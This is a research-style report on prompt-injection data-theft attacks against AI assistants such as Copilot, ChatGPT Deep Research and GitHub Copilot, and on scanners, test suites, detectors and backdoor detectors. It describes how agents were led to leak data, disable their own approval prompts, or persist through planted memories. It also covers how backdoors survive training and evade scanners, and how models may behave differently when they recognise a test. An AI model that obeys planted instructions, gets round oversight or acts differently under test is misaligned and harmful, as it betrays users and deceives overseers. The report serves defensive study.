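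*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that even after publication, Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the NVD scored it at 7.5. Both agreed that an attacker needed no privileges and no action from the user, so the difference came from other parts of the scoring formula.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included stripping the relevant types of links and images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. These changes make it harder for data to leak, but the model can still treat an email as an instruction.

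Researchers carried out the EchoLeak attack, and similar attacks already existed, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in describing it as the first known case of attackers using prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product, Copilot, that researchers reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An email could make Copilot retrieve private messages and hide their contents in a link, but the user had to click the link. EchoLeak's main advance was to remove that step. In a blog post, Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

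### ReLeak: the same product a year later

Aim Labs later became Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. As in EchoLeak, an email stayed unread until the user asked Copilot for something and Copilot's search retrieved it.

The three attacks differed in how they sent data out. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. Copilot runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to block outgoing traffic but failed to do so. The image route passed through Microsoft's search engine Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). Ravia's 2025 report had already listed Bing among the sites from which Copilot's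 page could load images.

Microsoft again fixed the flaws on its own side, on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. As with EchoLeak, a customer's scan on 2 December, the day before disclosure, would have correctly come back clean. But a scan in early September would also have come back clean, while all three routes were open.

The security company Varonis also found leaks in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a chain of flaws the company had discovered, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported another of its discoveries, CoSnitch, in August 2026.

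| Flaw | What the attack relied on | When Microsoft fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw reported in February 2024 | An email, then a click on a link in Copilot's answer | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | An email | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | A click on a link to a Microsoft site | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Malicious web addresses and changes to Copilot's memory | By August 2026 |
| ReLeak | An email | September and November 2026 |

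Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it benefits from this conclusion. The fixes for EchoLeak may also have held, since the researchers needed new ways to get data out. But if the model still follows instructions in emails, Microsoft has to find and block every such route, because an attacker needs only one.

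### A fix that researchers got round

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent can search a user's Gmail account and browse the web. In 2025, the security company Radware found that hidden text in an email could make the agent look up private information in the inbox and send it to an attacker by adding it to a web address and visiting that address. Radware named the attack ShadowLeak and reported it to OpenAI on 18 June.

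Visiting web pages was part of the agent's job, so this attack did not need a faulty link filter or a service that could relay requests. The attack broke the boundary between reading an email and acting on it. The agent ran on OpenAI's computers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the outgoing request might therefore leave no trace in the user's browser or the company's own monitoring.

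OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and told Radware on 3 September. Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026) explains that the fix restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them, so the model could no longer add stolen data to an address.

Radware's Zvika Babo reported a way around the fix that same September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. In the attack, called ZombieAgent, the attacker supplied complete web addresses in advance, and the agent leaked the data one character at a time by choosing which address to open.

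Every such request obeyed OpenAI's rule. The rule controlled what an address could contain, but a choice between addresses also carries information. Choosing one of n addresses can convey up to

log₂ n bits,

so a choice among 26 conveys about 4.7 bits, enough to identify one letter. OpenAI had made the leak slower without closing it.

ZombieAgent could also persist even if the email that started it was deleted. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describes how Radware planted instructions in the agent's long-term memory.

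OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent in mid-December, and Radware published its report on 8 January 2026. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the new rule stops the agent from opening links that come from emails, unless they are well-known public links. This restriction is stronger because an attacker normally can't see who visits a public page that somebody else runs. It does not stop the model from following an email's instructions in other ways.

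Throughout this period, customers had no version of the agent to scan and no patch to install. A scan would have found nothing the day before either disclosure, or in October, when OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak but not ZombieAgent. SecurityBrief reports Radware's view that companies' existing monitoring tools might also miss the activity. Customers could have disconnected ChatGPT from email, but they would have lost the feature.

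### A coding agent that could change its own settings

In the previous cases, the vendor ran the vulnerable software. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that also works on a programmer's own computer, inside editors such as Microsoft's VS Code. Its agent mode can write code and run commands, normally after asking the programmer to confirm.

In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how planted text could stop the agent from asking for confirmation before running commands. The agent could change files in the project folder without asking, and one of those files controlled whether it needed confirmation. An attacker could place instructions in source code, a web page or a bug report. If the agent read and followed them, it would turn off the confirmations and run the attacker's commands, which could give the attacker control of the programmer's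 computer.

Human approval failed as a safeguard because the agent could edit the rule that required it. This is a conventional permissions mistake, but an attacker had to manipulate the model to exploit it. Rehberger thought developers should easily catch such mistakes when they review a design for threats. At least two other researchers found the flaw independently.

Rehberger reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft, which was already tracking the problem, released a patch in August that customers could install. GCVE lists the flaw as affecting Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. The record appeared on 12 August, so a scanner that relied on it would have passed version 17.14.11 on 11 August and could have flagged the same version on 13 August.

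Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a different product from Visual Studio. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025) also names GitHub Copilot as affected but gives no versions. A scanner that used only the Visual Studio version range could therefore still have missed the setup Rehberger used.

The patch still did more than a filter for suspicious text could, because if the agent cannot change the setting without permission, this attack fails however the planted text is worded. But Rehberger had also told Microsoft about other files that the agent could use to run code, so a full repair had to cover more than one setting. He warned that programmers often use several agents in the same folder, and one agent might overwrite another's settings.

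The patch did not make the underlying models resistant to planted text. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found in tests that Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model at the time, could still be reliably tricked. He concluded that people needed to keep monitoring the agent's actions.

A later report showed that planted text could make Copilot's command-line version download and run malware without approval. According to sarelta's *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*, GitHub confirmed the finding but called it a known issue without significant security risk, and had no fix to announce. A customer who had installed every available update could remain exposed to behaviour the vendor had confirmed.

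### Ordinary bugs in AI products

In July 2026, Manifold Security described a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's AI browser assistant. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the assistant started certain built-in tasks in response to a click without checking that the user had made it. Another browser extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, so an attacker may not need to manipulate the model itself.

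Claude carried out a built-in task, so the fault lay in the code that accepted the click. A code scanner with a suitable rule could in principle find the missing check.

Real attackers also look for ordinary bugs. In late October and early November 2026, an attacker used an autonomous AI agent to search for a way into Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. The attack used more than 40 disposable accounts and sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). The agent looked for exposed files containing passwords or keys. It also tested for server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets outsiders make a company's server fetch an address they choose, including one on the company's private network.

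The attack on Perplexity failed, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies that Perplexity did not name. This is the closest documented counterpart to the manipulation cases, although it is not a completed breach of a known AI product.

A scanner can look for both weaknesses that the agent sought by checking whether a configuration file is publicly accessible and whether a site will fetch a harmless test address on request. This kind of flaw is also easier to repair, as Perplexity's defence shows. The attacker disguised internal addresses in several ways, but the company's software checked the real destination when it connected. Microsoft's classifier for EchoLeak had no such fixed destination to check and had to infer an email's purpose from its wording.

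Some attacks combine both routes. Reddy and Gujral classify EchoLeak's use of the Teams service as server-side request forgery. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, SearchLeak used the same type of flaw in Bing, along with a timing bug in the software that cleans up web content. Scanners could in principle have found parts of both chains, and closing any one link would have stopped those particular attacks. This supports the view that ordinary security work can prevent much of the harm from manipulation. ShadowLeak fits that view less well because the agent sent the data out through a function that was working as intended.

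Sensitive data can also leak through the companies that run AI services. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent popular AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos attributed such leaks to compromised providers, unauthorised access to customers' prompts and poor data handling. An attacker could therefore obtain what a user had typed without manipulating the user's assistant.

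### Demonstrations and real attacks

Most detailed reports of manipulation describe demonstrations by researchers. Researchers found EchoLeak, ReLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the GitHub Copilot flaw and reported them to the vendors, and none has a publicly confirmed victim. Constantin counted four research attacks on AI agents in about ten days of July 2026.

Public descriptions often blur the difference between researchers' tests and crimes. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, called ReLeak a "campaign" in the headline, which suggests criminals were at work. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that data theft had already occurred, but SecurityWeek describes the same events as a demonstration by Radware. A count of victims based on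 such entries could include researchers' tests.

Criminals do attempt manipulation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covered emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that were meant to deceive both the human recipient and any AI assistant that read them. Both findings show that attackers had put manipulative text where real systems might read it. For a theft to succeed, an agent would have to read the text, comply, and have the access needed to do harm.

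Instructions that manipulate AI agents may even come from a legitimate supplier. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning instructions for AI agents to provide details such as the user's login name, the agent's model and the instructions it was working under. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts.

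The developer's checks indicated that the responses came from Alibaba Cloud's real service over a connection with a valid certificate. A scan confirming that the tool was genuine and up to date would have been correct, but it would not have shown whether an agent should obey the tool's output. There is no evidence that any agent sent back the requested details.

### From what is possible to how often it happens

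One successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed, since researchers can try many approaches and publish the one that works. Ravia's team, for example, searched Microsoft's approved sites until it found a suitable service. Rehberger's invisible-text version of the GitHub Copilot attack worked several times, but he cautioned that such text often made the attack unreliable and that models often refused it.

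Systems in everyday use also differ from the researchers' test setups. A company might have disconnected its assistant from email, or an employee might never ask a question that retrieves the attacker's message. Case reports can't be used to estimate how often an attack succeeds, because they don't include how many attempts real systems receive and what happens to each one.

The lack of confirmed victims, like a missing CVE record, is weak evidence if such events rarely become public. Somebody has to notice the theft, recognise manipulation as the cause and publish the finding. Suppose there were 1,000 independent thefts, and each had only a 0.1% chance of passing through all these stages. The chance that the public would hear of none would be

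(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

These numbers are invented, but they show that many thefts could leave no public trace if detection were poor enough. Attacks such as ShadowLeak are especially easy for customers to miss because they happen on the vendor's computers. Research on other AI-related attacks has similar gaps. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of 289 reported attacks in which attackers used AI, warns that its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up.

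Vendors can look for victims more easily because they can search their own logs. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, which is stronger evidence than silence from customers would be. But its strength depends on what Microsoft logged and how it searched, and the company has an interest in reassuring its customers.

The official record for the GitHub Copilot flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on 13 August 2025, one day after the record appeared, so it could not cover any later attacks on programmers who had not installed the patch.

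## Experiments on tools that look for manipulation

In most of these cases, an ordinary scanner had nothing to find, so security companies and researchers have built scanners specifically for AI. Some search saved model files for malicious code, while others send test prompts to a model, check incoming text for attacks, or look for backdoors. These tools catch attacks, but experiments show that their success rates can collapse when an attacker knows what the tools look for.

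### Malicious code in model files

Developers often download models from public sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts millions of them. Some are in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why loading these files is risky. A pickle file is a small program that an interpreter inside Python runs to rebuild the model. It can import a function by name and run it. Software libraries need this feature to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use it to run commands on the computer that loads the file, before the model has received any input.

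Newer formats such as Safetensors store only the weights, so they can't carry such instructions, but pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a setting that restricts what a pickle file can do. PyTorch's documentation presented this setting as safe, but according to Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could still run commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and version 2.6.0 as fixed. It rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 under CVSS version 3 and 9.3 under version 4. A dependency scanner can find an affected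 version of PyTorch, and upgrading removes the flaw, but the scan doesn't show whether a particular model file contains an attack.

Most model-file scanners read the file without loading it and check the functions it references against a list. ModelScan has a list of dangerous functions, Fickling has a list of safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs, has both kinds of list.

Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. It missed nine of the malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 of the harmless ones. Five of the nine used functions that were not on its list of unsafe functions. The developers could add those functions, but an attacker can look for others, and many functions are harmless or dangerous depending on how a program uses them.

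Restricted loaders block every function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch's own loader blocked all 84 malicious models, but it also blocked 95 of the 252 harmless ones. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues designed, analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models need. It also blocked all the malicious models, along with 51 of the harmless ones.

### What a "Safe" label meant on Hugging Face

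Hugging Face runs several scanners on each uploaded model and shows users the most serious result. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested this arrangement with 11 files. Six of the files exploited flaws that the researchers had discovered in Keras and Skops, two tools for saving and loading models. The researchers uploaded the files several weeks after the flaws became public, giving the scanner companies some time to respond.

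| Type of file | Number | Labeled "Safe" | Labeled "Unsafe" | No final label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two malicious files labeled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. One scanner reported "No issue" and another reported that the file was "not a model", and the site based its label on these results. PickleScan recognised a malicious pickle file under some file extensions but reported that the same file was "not a pickle" under others.

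Eleven files are too few to estimate how often the scanners fail, and Hugging Face may have improved them since. But using the same label for "we checked and found nothing" and "we could not check" is a problem however often the scanners fail, because people rely on the label. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable using a site with built-in scanning.

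### Running the model to see what it does

A scanner can also load the model and monitor what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that runs each model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer. ModelShield then identifies which requests came from the model and compares them with 195 patterns of malicious activity.

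A scan of 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026 found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One, which could have given an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it, had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times. ModelScan detected 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%.

This comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 models are the ones it found, so a malicious model that it missed would not count against it. ModelShield could also miss a hidden program that waits for a particular input, because the artificial inputs it generates may not include that one.

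False alarms are another problem. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). Their own scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then analyses how the file would use each function. On a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it found every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Qin and colleagues assembled this collection themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered, so the developers of other scanners had no chance to prepare for it.

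Even a 0.7% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. About 4 in 10,000 of the Hugging Face models that Ali and Case scanned were malicious. At that rate, a scanner like DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms for every 4 real ones, and PickleScan would raise about 2,500. Staff who review these alarms may start to ignore them.

Better scanners could solve much of this, because a file either runs malicious code or it doesn't. But none of these tools checks how the model answers questions. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between malicious code in a model's files and hidden behaviour in its weights. A Safetensors file can hold a backdoored model without containing any code. ModelShield does run the model, but a recruiting model makes the same requests to the operating system whether it recommends the right candidate or the wrong one.

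### Test suites that send stored attacks

A behavioural test suite sends a collection of attacks to a running model and grades the responses. Open-source examples include garak, PyRIT, Giskard and promptfoo. *garak* (2024) describes four main components. Generators connect the tool to the model, probes send the attacks, detectors grade the responses, and buffs vary the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them. The design lets security staff with little knowledge of machine learning test a model.

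Garak relies largely on a collection of known attacks, much as a version-based scanner relies on known vulnerabilities. However, a further module can learn from successful attempts and generate new attacks.

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard and a fourth tool. Garak had more than 20 pairs of attacks and grading methods and focused on jailbreaks, while Giskard had nine pairs. PyRIT instead used one language model to write attacks and another to grade the results, and let users edit the instructions for both. Developers update these tools often, so the counts are probably out of date. But the tools also differ in design, so passing one suite is not equivalent to passing another.

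A larger collection of tests isn't always more relevant, either. The recruiting company might learn less from twenty jailbreak tests than from one test with hidden text in a CV, since it is worried about biased recommendations rather than forbidden content.

Grading is also difficult. A program can check whether a response contains a certain phrase, but it may miss a harmful answer in different words or flag a refusal that quotes the phrase. A language model can judge the meaning, but it makes mistakes too. Suppose a fraction s of attacks succeed, the grader recognises a fraction d of those successes, and it wrongly counts a fraction f of the failed attacks as successes. The suite will then report a success rate of

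s × d + (1 − s) × f.

If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the grader recognises 80% of successes and misjudges 2% of failures, it will report about 28 successes, of which only 8 are real. The other 2 real successes will be among the roughly 972 attacks it marks as failures, which nobody is likely to check.

Grading errors also weaken a clean result. The earlier calculation, that 1,000 clean tests put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, assumed perfect grading. If the grader recognises only half of successful attacks, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to about 0.6%.

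The recruiting company can avoid some of these errors by testing each CV with and without the planted text. Ordinary code can compare the two scores, so nobody has to judge whether an answer looks manipulated. The company would still have to choose the planted text and repeat each test, and the results would apply only to text of that kind.

### Attackers who adapt and models that recognise tests

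In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li point out that most safety benchmarks use attacks that researchers collected before the evaluation. Their own benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another over several rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first attempt, it succeeded at most 1% of the time. A test suite that stopped there would make the system look nearly secure, even though a real attacker could learn from the response and try something else.

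Some models have also shown signs of recognising that they are being tested. A model that behaves more cautiously during tests will look safer than it is. Signs of recognition therefore make a passing result harder to interpret, even though they do not prove that the model changes its behaviour.

Stored attacks may be particularly easy to recognise as tests because many of them are public and look unlike ordinary work. Developers can make tests more realistic by using real documents and tools, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue. Conventional scanning doesn't have this problem, since Apache 2.2.31 has the same defect whether or not anyone is checking for it.

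### Filters for hostile input

An input detector reads text before it reaches the model and blocks anything it classifies as hostile. Microsoft's classifier for Copilot, which failed to stop EchoLeak, was one example. Detectors work on live traffic, so of the tools described here, only a detector would examine the candidate's doctored CV.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) compares these detectors to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on a website without repairing the site. Both can be useful as a safety net. Like Ball and colleagues, Red Hat notes that a detector usually has to be faster, and therefore less capable, than the model it protects. A detector as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive.

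The proofs described earlier do not fully support Red Hat's additional claim that researchers have proved such filters will always be vulnerable. The practical argument is stronger because it requires only that the detector make mistakes an attacker can find.

Detectors also block harmless text. Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, gives the example of a translation service that filters out prompt injections and therefore can't translate an article about prompt injection. The recruiting system could similarly block the CV of a security specialist who describes experience in testing AI systems.

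The rarity of attacks makes these errors more costly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 7 in every 10,000 résumés contained a direct instruction to the model. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The share of flagged résumés that really contain an instruction is

(0.0007 × 0.9) / (0.0007 × 0.9 + 0.9993 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06.

Among 10,000 applicants, the detector would flag about 6 who had tried to manipulate the system and 100 who had not. The error rates are invented, but they show why a company should not automatically reject everyone whose CV is flagged. A less sensitive detector would flag fewer innocent applicants but miss more attacks.

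### Tests with adaptive attacks

Developers of defences often report that almost no attacks get through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, examined whether such results hold up for 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of the 12, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

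The original evaluations of the 12 defences generally used fixed collections of attacks, or automated methods that were weak or took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which they designed with knowledge of each defence and improved through repeated attempts. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

This is the best experimental evidence against relying on a detector's published score. Good results against known attacks poorly predicted results against new ones, as in the jailbreak experiments by Ye and colleagues. The 12 defences used various techniques, so the problem is not limited to input detectors.

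The result doesn't mean that 90% of everyday attacks would succeed. Nasr and colleagues had considerable resources, but a job applicant who submits one CV and never sees the score has little opportunity to adapt. A detector might stop most such applicants. It would offer much less protection to an email assistant that a well-funded attacker can study by opening their own account.

Willison argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is inadequate because attackers will find the remaining 1%. This standard is sensible for an agent with access to private files. He accepts that a 95% effective defence may be good enough for a system that can do little damage.

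### How few documents can create a backdoor

A test suite is unlikely to find a backdoor because it would have to include the trigger by chance. Researchers used to assume that attackers would need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to plant a backdoor, which would be very difficult for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

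Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

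For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or roughly one document in 600,000 if the other documents were about the same length. An earlier study had assumed that an attacker would need 0.1% of the data, which would have been about 155,000 documents of that length.

The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage that adapts an existing model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on whether the backdoor worked. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and performed about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained without poisoned data.

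These experiments show that developers can't rely on the size of their training data for protection, but they don't show that an attacker could easily compromise a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours might require more documents. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that normally follows.

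### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers designed for models whose weights are available. The scanner exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that created the backdoor, and it doesn't require prior knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings, and the outputs often include pieces of the poisoned training data. The scanner then looks for recurring fragments, since one of them may be the trigger.

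Next, it adds each fragment x to several ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

score(x) = average of (γA + δH + ζD).

A measures how much attention the model gives the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt. H mainly measures how random the output is, and D measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight these three terms. A real trigger tends to make A, H and D all low, because the model processes it separately from the rest of the prompt and switches to a narrow set of unusual outputs. The scanner then tries the ten fragments with the lowest scores and checks whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour.

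Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. The trigger made 41 of these models produce a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the trigger was present, and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, it found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still activated the behaviour. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

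With only thirteen clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, by the same calculation as for clean tests. The last step also used a different measure for each type of backdoor. It compared answers for similarity to detect the fixed sentence and used a code scanner to detect the insecure code. The backdoor scanner may not require knowledge of the attacker's goal, but someone still has to choose a measure that would reveal it. Detecting a backdoor that slightly raised certain candidates' scores would probably require another measure.

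The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase that produces a fixed response. Microsoft says the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. It can't examine a model that is available only through an online service, so customers of ChatGPT or Copilot could not use it to check those services.

### Other backdoors and adaptive attackers

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a different backdoor, triggered by any message expressing obsession with Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. The researchers generated 512 outputs from the model and found only one related to the backdoor. That output was about Harry Potter but would not have activated the backdoor.

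The researchers ran only part of the scanner, using one setting rather than Microsoft's 510 and leaving out the later steps. The result still suggests that a trigger based on meaning may leave fewer recognisable traces than a phrase repeated word for word in every poisoned example.

Another method examines the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. The researchers fixed their procedure before testing it on new triggers in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

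They then considered an attacker who knew which parts of the model the scan examined and trained the backdoor to avoid detection. The scan found none of these 16 backdoors. In the eight models where they used random noise to mislead the scan, the backdoor still worked every time.

In eight of the modified models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scan examined, but stronger signals elsewhere hid it in the overall ranking. A better method might recover the trigger, although an attacker could then adapt again. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in principle, but this attacker needed only a simple change to defeat a particular scanner.

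### When the scanner itself can be manipulated

Some newer scanners use language models to look for flaws in ordinary websites. *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, a guide from PortSwigger, a company that makes web security tools, explains that a traditional web scanner follows fixed rules and can't interpret the purpose of a page. An AI-powered scanner can read the page, choose what to test next, and detect mistakes in the site's logic. It might find the flaw that let one applicant open another's file.

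An AI scanner has to read text that outsiders wrote, such as comments and product reviews. If it treats that text as an instruction, an attacker can redirect it. PortSwigger warns that a manipulated scanner could delete accounts, reveal confidential data or send requests to internal systems. Scanners often run inside a company's network with a logged-in account, so they may be able to reach systems that the attacker cannot.

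PortSwigger doesn't report how often this happens. It recommends giving the scanner a separate test account with few permissions and enforcing those permissions in the website's own software.

Language models that detect hostile input or grade test results face a similar risk. An attack can include text addressed to the detector, and a manipulated model's answer can include text that influences the grader. These models usually have fewer permissions than a scanner with an administrator's account, but a false "pass" can still mislead the people who rely on it.

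### What a pass means

Suppose the recruiting company uses a downloaded model and checks it with all four types of tool.

| Tool | What the company can say after a pass | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model-file scanner | "The scanner supports this format and found no malicious code that it recognises." | The model could respond badly to any CV |
| Behavioural test suite | "This version resisted these attacks during the test, as far as the grader could tell." | A new attack could work, or the model could behave differently outside the test |
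| Input detector | "This CV did not look like an attack to the detector." | The model could still follow an instruction in the CV |
| Backdoor detector | "The scan found no trigger of the kinds it can recover." | The model could have another kind of backdoor, or follow hidden text without one |

Each statement applies only to what the company tested. If the company later gives the model access to email, for example, the earlier tests will not have covered the harm a manipulated model could do through email.

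A failed test is often more informative than a passed one. If a backdoor scanner finds a phrase that makes a model write insecure code, anyone with the model can confirm the result by adding the phrase to a prompt. If a test prompt makes an agent email a private file, the company knows it may need to remove one of the agent's permissions.

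## Experiments on repairing a model's behaviour

If a test shows that the recruiting model obeys hidden text in a CV, the company will want to repair it, which could mean changing its instructions, training it further, editing its weights or replacing it with another model. These repairs can help a great deal, and the newest models resist many attacks that worked on earlier ones. But a model's owner has less reason to trust such a repair than a software patch.

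### What people expect of a patch

To fix the Apache memory flaw, developers changed only the code that handles one kind of login header. An engineer could read the changed lines, send a malformed header, and confirm that the server returned no old data. The fix covered every header of that kind, so nobody had to list the bad ones. Patches sometimes break other features, so organisations often try them on a few machines first. But developers can see which code they changed and test whatever depends on it.

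One can judge a repair by whether the change is local, whether anyone can verify its effect, whether it prevents the whole class of failure, and whether it breaks anything else.

A repair to a language model is hard to confine to one behaviour and hard to verify. Further training usually adjusts a very large number of weights in small steps, and each weight may contribute to many different answers. Training aimed at hidden text in CVs might therefore also change how the model summarises a report. Engineers cannot read the difference between two sets of weights the way they read changed code, so they have to rely on behavioural tests. Even a thousand tests without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%. In Spring and colleagues' terms, a repair that only makes attacks less likely to work is a mitigation rather than a fix.

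### Changing the instructions

The quickest repair is to add a sentence to the system prompt. The recruiting company could tell its model to ignore any instructions in a CV, and could remove the sentence if it caused problems. The edit is easy to read, but its effect is hard to predict because the model's answer depends on the whole prompt, including the candidate's CV.

Vendors also change system prompts to address safety problems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company addressed the model's safety regressions largely by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site, and left changes to training for later releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, reports that the site's safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests, but the instructions did not help in every test. In longer conversations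 about elections, the model responded appropriately 90% of the time without the site's prompt and 88% with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

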